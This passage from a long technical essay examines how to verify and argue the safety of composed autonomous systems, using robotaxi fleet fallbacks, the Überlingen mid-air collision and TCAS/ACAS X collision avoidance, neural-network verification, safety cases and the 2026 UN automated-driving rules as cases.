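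A car's backup usually stops the car, which is safe for one car in a suitable place. If hundreds of taxis stop this way, they can block a city's streets, as the Waymo stoppages showed on a smaller scale. A proof about each taxi's backup does not cover this, because the proof's set C contains only that taxi's limits.

Suppose a fault shared by all 800 taxis in the earlier example stops them at the same moment, and each has a latched switch that only a remote agent can release. The twenty agents can release 40 taxis a minute. They release 80 in the first two minutes, which leaves 720 waiting, and the last one waits 20 minutes. If the fleet-level limit allows five taxis to wait longer than two minutes, at most 85 may stop at once.

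This number plays the same role for the fleet as the 11 metres did for the car. A fleet-level monitor has to act while the fleet can still recover, before the streets are full. It could, for example, limit how many taxis operate in an area served by one power supply or phone network, so that no single failure stops more than 85. Setting this limit, unlike calculating the braking distance, requires knowing which failures the taxis share.

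The fallback also has to be coordinated. If the monitor responds to a growing queue by ordering every taxi to stop immediately, it causes the blockage it was meant to prevent. It could instead send the taxis to different parking places, keep some streets clear for fire engines, and have agents free the front taxi in a line first. A central coordinator needs a phone connection, so each taxi also needs a rule it can follow without one, such as leaving the traffic lane before it stops. Engineers have to simulate the whole fleet with this rule, because hundreds of taxis looking for a place at the kerb may get in each other's way.

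## Aircraft collision avoidance, tested and proved

Airliners carry a collision avoidance unit that tracks nearby traffic and issues an instruction to climb or descend when a collision threatens. It works only if the pilots fly the manoeuvre, and they may not comply. Engineers have run such units through tens of millions of simulated encounters, and researchers have proved theorems about them, so simulation and proof can be compared on one system.

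### The collision over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, covers a collision in 2002 and describes how the standard system, TCAS II, works. Once a second, the unit recalculates how long it will take another aircraft to reach its closest point. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it issues an advisory such as "climb, climb". The units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". At the time, air traffic controllers learned of an advisory only if a crew reported it by radio.

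On 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a chartered Tupolev 154 approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the collision avoidance units on both aircraft issued their advisories.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing's unit | Tupolev's unit | Distance (nautical miles) |
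|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning | 9.9 |
| 21:34:56 | "Descend" | "Climb" | 7.1 |
| 21:35:10 | "Increase descent" | "Climb" still in force | 4.3 |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase descent" still in force | "Increase climb" | 1.5 |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision | 0 |

The Boeing's crew followed the advisory and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

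Either the collision avoidance units or the controller's instruction alone should have prevented the collision, but together they led both aircraft to descend. If both crews had followed their units, the aircraft would have moved apart. BFU also concludes that the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision if the units had not reacted.

In the language of contracts, the TCAS units relied on the assumption that crews would follow the advisories, but nobody had guaranteed it. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also listed controllers' instructions among the most important protections against collisions and called TCAS an additional instrument. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement.

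### Why the units did not reverse their advice

TCAS II version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse an advisory during an encounter. This was meant for cases in which one crew did the opposite of what its unit advised. However, the system could reverse an advisory only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first one, at least four seconds remained, and the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. But the two aircraft had started about 50 feet apart in altitude and descended at similar rates, and they were still within 100 feet eight seconds before the collision.

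Another rule allowed only one of the two units to start a reversal. According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, this was the unit with the lower transponder address. Going by the addresses in BFU's report, that was the Tupolev's unit. But each unit projected the aircraft's paths as if its own crew were following its instructions. In the Tupolev unit's projection, its aircraft would climb at 25 feet per second while the Boeing descended at about the same rate, so the gap would grow by roughly 50 feet per second, but the actual gap hardly changed.

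Analysts had identified this flaw in early 2000, about two years before the Überlingen collision. Chabert reports that they found it in a set of realistic encounters in which a pilot follows a controller's late instruction and moves against the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew later did. They drafted a correction the same year. Real cases followed in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) names the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in the 2001 accident in Japan.

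### Testing the correction

The first draft would have helped in only half the cases, because it left the address rule in place. The revised version makes a unit check whether its own aircraft is moving against the advisory and, if so, stop assuming that the crew will comply. It also lets the unit order a reversal when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart.

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, first estimated how urgent the correction was. One European airline had experienced two such failures in 14 months, or about 423,000 flight hours. Scaled up to all of Europe, with a 0.46% chance that a failure ends in a collision, that rate implies one collision every four years. With only two events, the estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the failure rate corresponds to between about one collision a year and one in 30 years. Even the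 low end is about 2.6 collisions per billion flight hours, above the limit of one per billion that aviation commonly applies to catastrophic failures.

Several teams then simulated the old and the revised logic. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

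The encounters came from encounter models, which are scenario distributions for aircraft. The table shows the results when one of the two crews ignores its advisories.

| Team | Encounter model | Old logic | Revised logic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | United States | 9.7% | 8.1% | 16% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | European | 23.1% | 20.2% | 13% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | International standard | 42.2% | 32.0% | 24% |
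| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% | 12% |
| European team | International standard | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |

All five comparisons favour the revised logic. But for the old logic on the international standard model, one team obtained a risk ratio of 42.2% and another 11.0%. Each run contained about a million encounters, so chance cannot explain the difference. The teams may have used different settings, but Zeitlin and colleagues give no reason for it. The simulations are therefore much better evidence that the revision is an improvement than of how safe either version is.

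The case for the revision also depended on how pilots behave. If every crew followed every advisory, the revised logic would be slightly more dangerous than the old one, though the risk would be tiny with either. The revised logic is safer once compliance falls below about 99%. Radar recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. Without these recordings, a simulation that assumed perfect compliance would have counted against the revision.

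Engineers also read the proposed code by hand and found a few significant logical errors. The simulations could not replace this review, because a run reveals an error only if it reaches the faulty branch and the error changes the outcome.

The revision became part of version 7.1, which also changed an instruction to pilots. According to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), crews often responded wrongly to "adjust vertical speed, adjust", so the new version tells them to "level off". FlightGlobal reported that the European regulator proposed to require version 7.1 in new aircraft from March 2012 and in existing ones by December 2015. The second deadline was nearly 16 years after analysts identified the flaw. According to an analysis that FlightGlobal cites, Europe had eight other failures of this kind in one five-year period, and only chance prevented a collision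 in each.

### An advisory table computed from costs

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the American aviation regulator (FAA) used a table of advice that a computer works out from probabilities and costs. Each entry stands for a situation, described by the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest and the current advisory. The engineers assign a high cost to a near collision and low costs to advisories and reversals. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards in time, using

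V(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, a is a possible advisory (including none), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The table stores the values the unit uses to select the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. In one situation, the probability of a near collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 5 without the advisory and 1 + 1 = 2 with it, so the table specifies an advisory. In another situation, the probabilities are 0.05% and 0.01%. The expected penalties are then 0.5 and 1.1, so the table specifies no advisory, although one would make a near collision five times less likely. A table computed this way balances safety against unnecessary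 alarms, and it will leave some avoidable risk by design.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, cite FAA results for a late prototype on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS 7.1 | With ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, learned from American radar data | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
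| SA01, labelled like the reversal flaw | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X was safer in all three sets, and in another set of 293,101 encounters it issued 52% fewer alerts, so it also disturbed pilots less often. As with the TCAS revision, the comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures. The near-collision rate of ACAS X is twice as high in the second set as in the first and more than a hundred times as high in the third, so it depends far more on the choice of encounters than on the number of runs.

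### What adaptive stress testing found

These simulations show how often near collisions occur. To find out how they occur, Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing, described earlier, which searches for the most probable failure, to prototypes of ACAS X. The search controlled how the pilots flew when no advisory was in force. For the unit, they ran the FAA's actual software as a black box.

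A search from 100 starting situations with two aircraft found a near collision in 18. Because the search sought out failures, this share is not a failure rate. The other 82 situations are not known to be safe. Ordinary random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions.

Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, a unit issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the crew responded. The crew then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and the reversal of the instruction came too late. Most failures needed several unusual conditions at once, such as aircraft turning towards each other while one was also climbing or descending.

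With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches ended in a near collision, and some of these revealed a flaw that no test with two aircraft could show. The units coordinate in pairs, assigning one aircraft in each pair to go up and the other to go down. An aircraft between two others can therefore receive conflicting messages, in which case it stays level while the others pass above and below it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three units advised the same vertical speed. The crews complied, and the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

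A further experiment searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting situations, the search kept the ten best runs for each. It found 28 runs, from 10 starting situations, with a near collision under ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 runs, from 22 starting situations, with one under TCAS but not ACAS X. One cause of the ACAS X failures was that it tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. ACAS X was safer overall, but an airline that switched to it would face some rare failures that TCAS avoids.

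The simulator had perfect sensors and no air traffic controller. Its pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. They could fly the wrong way during the delay, but not afterwards. This search therefore could not have produced the Überlingen collision, in which one crew descended against its advisory for more than half a minute.

### The region in which an advisory is safe

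Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues approached ACAS X from the other side. In 2015, and in a longer version in 2017, they used a hybrid-system model, as in the proof about highway traffic, to show when an advisory prevents a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their central theorem. With L for the condition that an advisory is safe, it reads

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

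The star means the steps inside the brackets may repeat any number of times. In each round, the unit either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. If the initial conditions hold and the first advisory satisfies L, which serves as the invariant, no collision occurs in any number of rounds.

A simplified example shows what L contains. Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and close at 800 feet per second. One unit advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or w = 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after d = 5 seconds and accelerates at a = 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity. Once the aircraft has reached the advised rate, the height it has gained after t seconds is

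w(t − d) − w²/(2a) = 25(t − 5) − 39 feet

It has gained 100 feet after about 10.6 seconds. The aircraft must still be at least 500 feet apart horizontally at that point, so the advisory is safe if they are at least 10.6 × 800 + 500, or about 9,000 feet, apart when the unit issues it. The full condition has to cover every combination of distance, height and speed.

Jeannin and colleagues stated L in two ways. The implicit form, which makes the theorem easier to prove, requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. A program cannot check infinitely many moments for each entry in a table, so the explicit form gives the boundaries of the region as formulas that a program can evaluate directly. Using these formulas, the researchers compared the table's advice with the region and found cases in which a prototype's advice conflicted with the theorem.

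Such a conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision. L requires the advisory to be sufficient on its own, but the unit can still strengthen it later. Suppose in the example only 10 seconds remain before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The climb gains just 86 feet in that time, so the advisory lies outside the region. If the unit orders a climb at 2,500 feet per minute five seconds after the first advisory, and the pilot responds three seconds later by accelerating at a third of gravity, the aircraft gains about 105 feet instead. For each conflict, engineers must therefore determine whether a later advisory would help, whether no advisory could have helped, or whether the table allows the risk to avoid too many alarms. The theorem shows which states to examine but not how often aircraft get into them.

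The proof also has to make assumptions about how the other aircraft moves. If the intruder in the example starts to climb at the same moment and rate, the gap stays at zero, as it nearly did at Überlingen. The original theorem therefore assumes limits on the intruder's manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. The theorem still covers only two aircraft, so it does not address conflicting messages among three aircraft.

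### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises left and right turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table is large, so researchers proposed compressing it into neural networks, which use less memory but approximate the table, so a proof about the table's advice would not automatically apply to them.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program for proving properties of such networks and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu. The program treats the network as a set of equations, adds the statement that the property is false, and searches for an input that satisfies both. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the chosen region. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could.

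A typical property is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. This property covers a single output, but a collision results from a sequence of outputs. Suppose the network advises a left turn in one second and a right turn in the next, and keeps alternating. Each output satisfies the property, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in TCAS, where the pilots' delay in responding to each advisory made two aircraft cross in height three times and nearly collide.

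A proof that rules out collisions has to cover the closed loop, in which each of the network's outputs changes the aircraft's position and so the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by rounding the aircraft's state before it enters the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program can calculate all its outputs in advance. The analysis works backwards from the collision states to check whether any encounter could lead to them. If none can, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, the rounding may have caused the result, so the analysis repeats with finer rounding.

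For the early prototype, this process found counterexamples in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. Bak and Tran refuted the safety claim that mattered, which proofs about single answers had not addressed. Their result concerns an early compression of the table, so it does not show that the table or any later version is unsafe.

It is also not evidence against the airliner version, which gives vertical advice. RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the next standard after TCAS, and the stress tests contributed to the certification case. A 2020 proposal to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, would allow ACAS X internationally as another option alongside TCAS, without requiring airlines to replace their existing units.

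### What each method found, missed and assumed

| Method | Found | Missed or left open | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring real flights | Reversal failures in service; pilots who did not comply | The true frequency, with only two events at one airline | That one airline represents Europe |
| Simulation on encounter models | Fewer near collisions with the revised TCAS and with ACAS X | The absolute risk, which varied fourfold between teams | The mix of encounters and the pilots' behaviour |
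| Adaptive stress testing | Height crossings during the pilot's delay; conflicting messages among three aircraft | Whether failures exist where the search found none; crews that never comply | Perfect sensors; pilots who obey after a fixed delay |
| Hybrid-system proof | The region in which one advisory is enough; conflicts with a prototype's advice | How often the conflicts occur; encounters of three aircraft | Limits on the intruder's motion and the pilot's response |
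| Proofs about single network answers | Whether a stated property holds for every input in a region | Collisions caused by a sequence of answers | That the listed properties are the right ones |
| Closed-loop analysis | Collisions with the early ACAS Xu networks | The safety of later versions | A model of how the aircraft move |

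## Assembling and judging the safety case

Each method leaves a gap that another has to fill. For example, a proof about a collision avoidance unit assumes that pilots respond to it, and only recordings of real flights can show how often they do. Someone therefore has to combine the results into a safety case and check it for remaining gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

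### A claim tree for a fleet of taxis

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that should together imply it below, and the evidence at the bottom. A common notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation. Many engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. Here is a small tree for the invented fleet of 800 taxis and twenty remote agents:

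- Top claim: a fleet of up to 800 taxis is acceptably safe in this city, within its operational design domain.
  - Braking claim: no taxi hits a stationary obstacle that comes into view in time.
    - Evidence: a proof from the contracts of the sensor, the braking program and the brakes, and recorded encounters that test the sensor's contract.
    - Assumption: full braking begins within 0.5 seconds.
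    - Doubt: a new device on the bus could delay brake messages. (Answered: these messages have their own time slots.)
  - Waiting claim: at most five taxis at a time wait longer than two minutes for a remote answer.
    - Evidence: 59 simulated blackouts with all 800 taxis and no violation.
    - Assumption: calls between taxis and agents get through.
    - Doubt: a crowd or a power cut may disable the phone network. (Open.)
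  - Access claim: a fire engine can get past any taxis that have stopped.
    - Evidence: simulated stops across the city, and a drill with the fire department.
    - Assumption: a taxi can leave the traffic lane without a phone connection.
    - Doubt: there may be no free space at the kerb. (Open.)
  - Coverage claim: the claims above cover every serious hazard.
    - Evidence: a hazard analysis of the taxis, the agents and the networks they share, with the fire department taking part.
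    - Doubt: everyone may have overlooked the same hazard. (Accepted, with monitoring for unusual stops.)

Some tools, including Vin and colleagues' ScenicProver, can generate such a case from contracts and their evidence.

The top claim follows only if the lower claims together imply it, and this step can fail even when separate teams have done good work on each branch. Suppose the braking team adds a monitor that stops a taxi when heavy rain makes its sensor unreliable, and only a remote agent can release the taxi. The monitor strengthens the braking claim, but if a cloudburst stops 200 taxis at once, the 20 agents can release only 80 in the first two minutes. The other 120 exceed the limit, so the waiting claim is false. The 59 simulated blackouts could have revealed this only if it rained in some of them and the simulated taxis had the new monitor.

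A reviewer therefore has to check the safeguards in each branch against the claims in all the others. Four branches require 12 checks, and twenty require 380. The reviewer also has to check what the evidence supports. Fifty-nine blackouts without a violation still allow for a violation in up to one blackout in 20, before accounting for any error in the simulator.

### Recording doubts

*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. The examples here concern the waiting claim.

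| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Nine taxis waited longer than two minutes in last month's outage |
| Undermining | The evidence | The simulator lost some of the taxis' requests without recording them |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | All 59 simulated blackouts happened on quiet afternoons |

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because the evidence itself is correct.

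Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts engineers have eliminated out of those they identified. This rewards looking for doubts, but the number is easy to inflate. A case with 18 of 20 doubts eliminated looks stronger than one with 4 of 6, although both have two left, and they may be the same two. A reviewer learns more from reading the remaining doubts than from the count.

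Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger, but that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

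### What each method contributes

| Method | What it ranges over | What it assumes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every control action in the diagram | The diagram shows every relevant controller and link | A loss, action or link that nobody listed |
| Random simulation | The scenario distribution | The distribution and the simulator match reality | Situations that the distribution never produces |
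| Falsification | The scenarios that the search tries | The score guides the search towards failures | Everything the search did not try |
| Proof from contracts | Every trace of a fixed set of components | Each contract's assumptions hold | Interactions that no contract mentions |
| Parameterised proof | Every number of agents | Every agent follows the modelled rule | Agents that behave differently |
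| Tests of learned perception | Images like the recorded ones | Future images resemble them | Errors that last for many frames |
| Runtime assurance | Anything the main controller may do | The monitor's inputs are right and the backup works | Many backups that act at once |
| Data from the road | Real operation so far | Software and conditions stay the same | Rare events that affect many vehicles |

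In the tree above, the waiting claim rests entirely on the simulation with 800 taxis, because the braking proof does not range over fleets.

### Guidance for composed systems

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, who commented on the San Francisco stoppages. The standard lists topics that the case must address, such as maintenance, data networks and people near the vehicle, but sets no pass mark for the product.

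UL 4600 allows a supplier to write a partial case for a component without knowing the final product. The supplier states its assumptions about the component's surroundings, and whoever builds the product has to show that they hold. This is in effect a contract written in prose, so it too leaves out any assumption that nobody noticed.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds after release. For the waiting claim, one indicator is how often more than five taxis exceed the limit. The length of the queue would give an earlier warning. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, an international document on automated driving. It aligns the result with established principles for harm caused by malfunctions and harm that occurs without any malfunction.

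SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), has eight stages. Engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, define a safe way of operating, and derive safety requirements. They then show that the design meets the requirements, deal with hazardous failures, plan for conditions outside the intended context, and verify the system. Each stage produces a part of the safety case.

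Composition matters most when the engineers divide a requirement on the system into requirements on its parts, because they have to justify that the parts' requirements are sufficient to meet it. This step failed for the two agents that blocked each other at the door. The outcome also depends on where the engineers draw the boundary of the system, as it does with the diagrams in a hazard analysis. The shared queue is part of the design only if the system is the whole fleet with its remote agents.

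In its guidance page *System-level verification*, York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme expects engineers to verify a whole system mostly through testing and simulation. It presents formal verification as an alternative but adds that engineers still need guidance on how to use it.

### Robots in a cloakroom

Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) deal with emergent behaviour directly in *AERoS*. They note that existing standards cover individual robots but not the safety of a swarm, so they adapted York's guidance on machine learning. AERoS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, design of the behaviour, verification and deployment. As in SACE, each stage contributes an argument to the safety case.

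Their example is a swarm of small robots that runs a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The robots collect jackets, store them in boxes and bring them back. One hazard is that robots block an important path. Abeywickrama and Wilson wrote requirements for the swarm as a whole, including these:

- No more than about 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time.
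- Every robot outside the delivery area has to move at least once every 100 seconds.
- Only about five robots at a time may request help from a trained worker, and each worker monitors 5 to 20 robots.
- If a tenth of the robots lose communication, the number of hard collisions may rise by about 0.1% at most.

The limit on requests for help is close to what was missing in San Francisco. Designers could meet that limit alone by preventing stuck robots from calling anyone, but the limits on stationary robots rule this out. However, the 10% limit becomes weaker as the swarm grows. It allows two stationary robots in a swarm of 20 and fifty in a swarm of 500, and fifty could block an exit. A fixed limit for each exit would be safer.

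The collision requirement is precise but practically impossible to test. To distinguish a 0.1% increase from chance, engineers would need about 8 million hard collisions with the fault and another 8 million without it. At one hard collision a day, that is about 22,000 years of simulated operation for each condition. Engineers could test a looser requirement that allows one or two extra collisions a month.

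Abeywickrama and Wilson choose the verification method to suit the requirement. They suggest simulation or physical tests for robots with faulty wheels, because such motion is hard to model, and a probabilistic model for the time robots spend standing still. They had a safety expert review the requirements, and they validated all but one in a simulated copy of their laboratory. The laboratory measures 4 by 4 metres, so it can't contain a swarm large enough for thousands of guests, and an effect that begins at a few hundred robots would not appear there. They leave a worked example of the entire process to future work. AERoS is therefore a good way to organise a safety case for a swarm, but nobody has yet used it to show that a large swarm is safe.

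### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules exist in two versions with the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the UN Regulation, now No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, is a template that each country can choose to turn into national law.

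The rules have four main parts:

- Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes by which it handles safety from design to retirement.
- The manufacturer submits a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. It has to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Test environments, including simulators, have to meet credibility criteria, for which the manufacturer needs an assessment like the one described earlier.
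- After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety problems to the authorities.

According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That is sensible, since the San Francisco taxis would probably have passed any fixed test with one taxi at one dark signal. But it also makes the rules depend heavily on how well the authorities can judge an argument.

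Proposed wording for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver. They may use either data on real drivers or a description of good behaviour, so two manufacturers could meet different standards under the same rule. The comparison is also of little use for a fleet, because human drivers have no equivalent to 800 vehicles all waiting for the same twenty people before they cross a junction.

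The Regulation should take effect around 30 January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July, and the Regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely because more than half of them took part in the vote and all of those agreed. An official also told the news agency AFP that the Regulation would enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald, though UN News expected this to happen in about a month.

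### Whether the UN rules cover fleets

The Regulation governs the approval of motor vehicles. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the draft's main provisions, and none of them sets a requirement for a fleet as a whole. A manufacturer could include the waiting claim in its safety case anyway, and an authority might demand it on the grounds that a blocked city is an unreasonable risk. But a manufacturer could argue that it only has to show that each vehicle is safe.

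Papers from October 2026, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, suggest that the countries involved regard remote support as unresolved. Britain proposed that they first agree on what terms such as "remote assistance" and "remote fleet management" mean. They might then write new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when it does not receive the remote support it expects, as happened in the December stoppage. Britain also raised questions about a manufacturer's obligations after a vehicle has stopped itself for safety, and pointed out that the Regulation has no provision for assessing some of its requirements.

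Another British paper considers whether authorities should approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments when several manufacturers buy the same system. It could also make the requirements harder to divide, leave legal responsibility unclear and allow a supplier to withhold information. These difficulties usually arise when components are combined, and they are worse here because the components belong to different companies. Japan wants the group to examine end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to reproduce and explain after an accident.

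The European Commission tested indicators for monitoring vehicles after release. On recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle in front ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3% of the time. A threshold on this indicator might catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal drives. If one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one flagged drive in 25,000 would end in one. Such an indicator can show whether a fleet's driving is getting riskier, but it can't identify the next crash. It also gives no warning of a queue for remote agents, because a stationary taxi can keep a safe distance from the car in front.

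*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not final proof that the technology works. The unfinished work on remote support is a good reason to agree.

### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September, according to the National Law Review (2026). The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, interacting safely with emergency services and driving autonomously only within the system's design limits.

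Like the UN rules, the draft compares the vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. It adds that any data on human drivers should represent people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This comparison is stricter than Waymo's, because Waymo's human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. The principles mostly describe how a vehicle should behave, but the draft also has the overall objective that automated vehicles make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet that regularly held up ambulances could fail this objective even if its vehicles never hit anyone.

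The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, so it should now consider adopting some or all of it or explain why it cannot. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. On 31 July, NHTSA began collecting comments on new guidance, and it will accept them until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and fleet operations. The guidance may therefore address the December problem more directly than the UN rules do, but it will be voluntary.

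### How far proof can go

Reviewers also have to decide how much proof to expect. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) argues that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, so he is unlikely to underestimate proof. His and Harel's main reasons are that the systems are too complex, with a changing number of agents that interact with people and machines, and that engineers lack adequate ways to model them. They also expect designers to depend more on runtime assurance, because nobody can list every cause of danger in advance.

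*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model can be probabilistic, so the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

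Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Someone would have to measure the world in great detail and keep checking that the model still fits it.

A partial answer is to make the model pessimistic, so that reality is no worse than the model allows. In the highway proof, this means requiring a longer gap between cars. At 30 metres per second, a car in the earlier example needed a gap of 39 metres, assuming the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the proof must also cover a car in front that hits something and stops instantly, the gap grows to 95 metres, or more than three seconds of driving. Few drivers leave such a gap, and other cars would keep moving into it. A model that allowed for everything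 would make it impossible to prove any moving car safe.

Much of the disagreement disappears once each side's claim is matched to a level of the tree. Sifakis and Harel are right about the top claim, because no existing proof covers a robotaxi fleet in a real city, with its pedestrians, phone network and fire engines. But Loos and colleagues' highway proof shows that proofs can sometimes handle a changing number of agents. Dalrymple and colleagues' programme is therefore most plausible for narrow claims that rest on a few assumptions engineers can measure or enforce. Testing the top claim is also an unsolved problem, and Sifakis and Harel themselves write that engineers still need adequate criteria for deciding when tests of such a system have succeeded.

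### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Which claim is about the fleet as a whole? | "Every vehicle is safe, so the fleet is too." |
| How many vehicles were in the largest simulated run? | "One, but we ran it a million times." |
| What do all the vehicles depend on? | "Nothing. They operate independently." |
| Who makes sure that each assumption holds? | "It's in the manual." |
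| What happens if all the backups act at once? | "Every vehicle comes to a safe stop." |
| Where does the scenario distribution come from? | "From normal operation last year." |
| What has changed since you collected the evidence? | "Only the software." |
| Who helped to list the hazards? | "Our engineers." |
| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | "We don't expect one." |
| Which doubts are still open? | "None." |

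At Überlingen, a rule in the flight manual was not enough to ensure that an assumption held. A safety case is stronger if it names a person or program that checks the assumption and states what the system does when the check fails.

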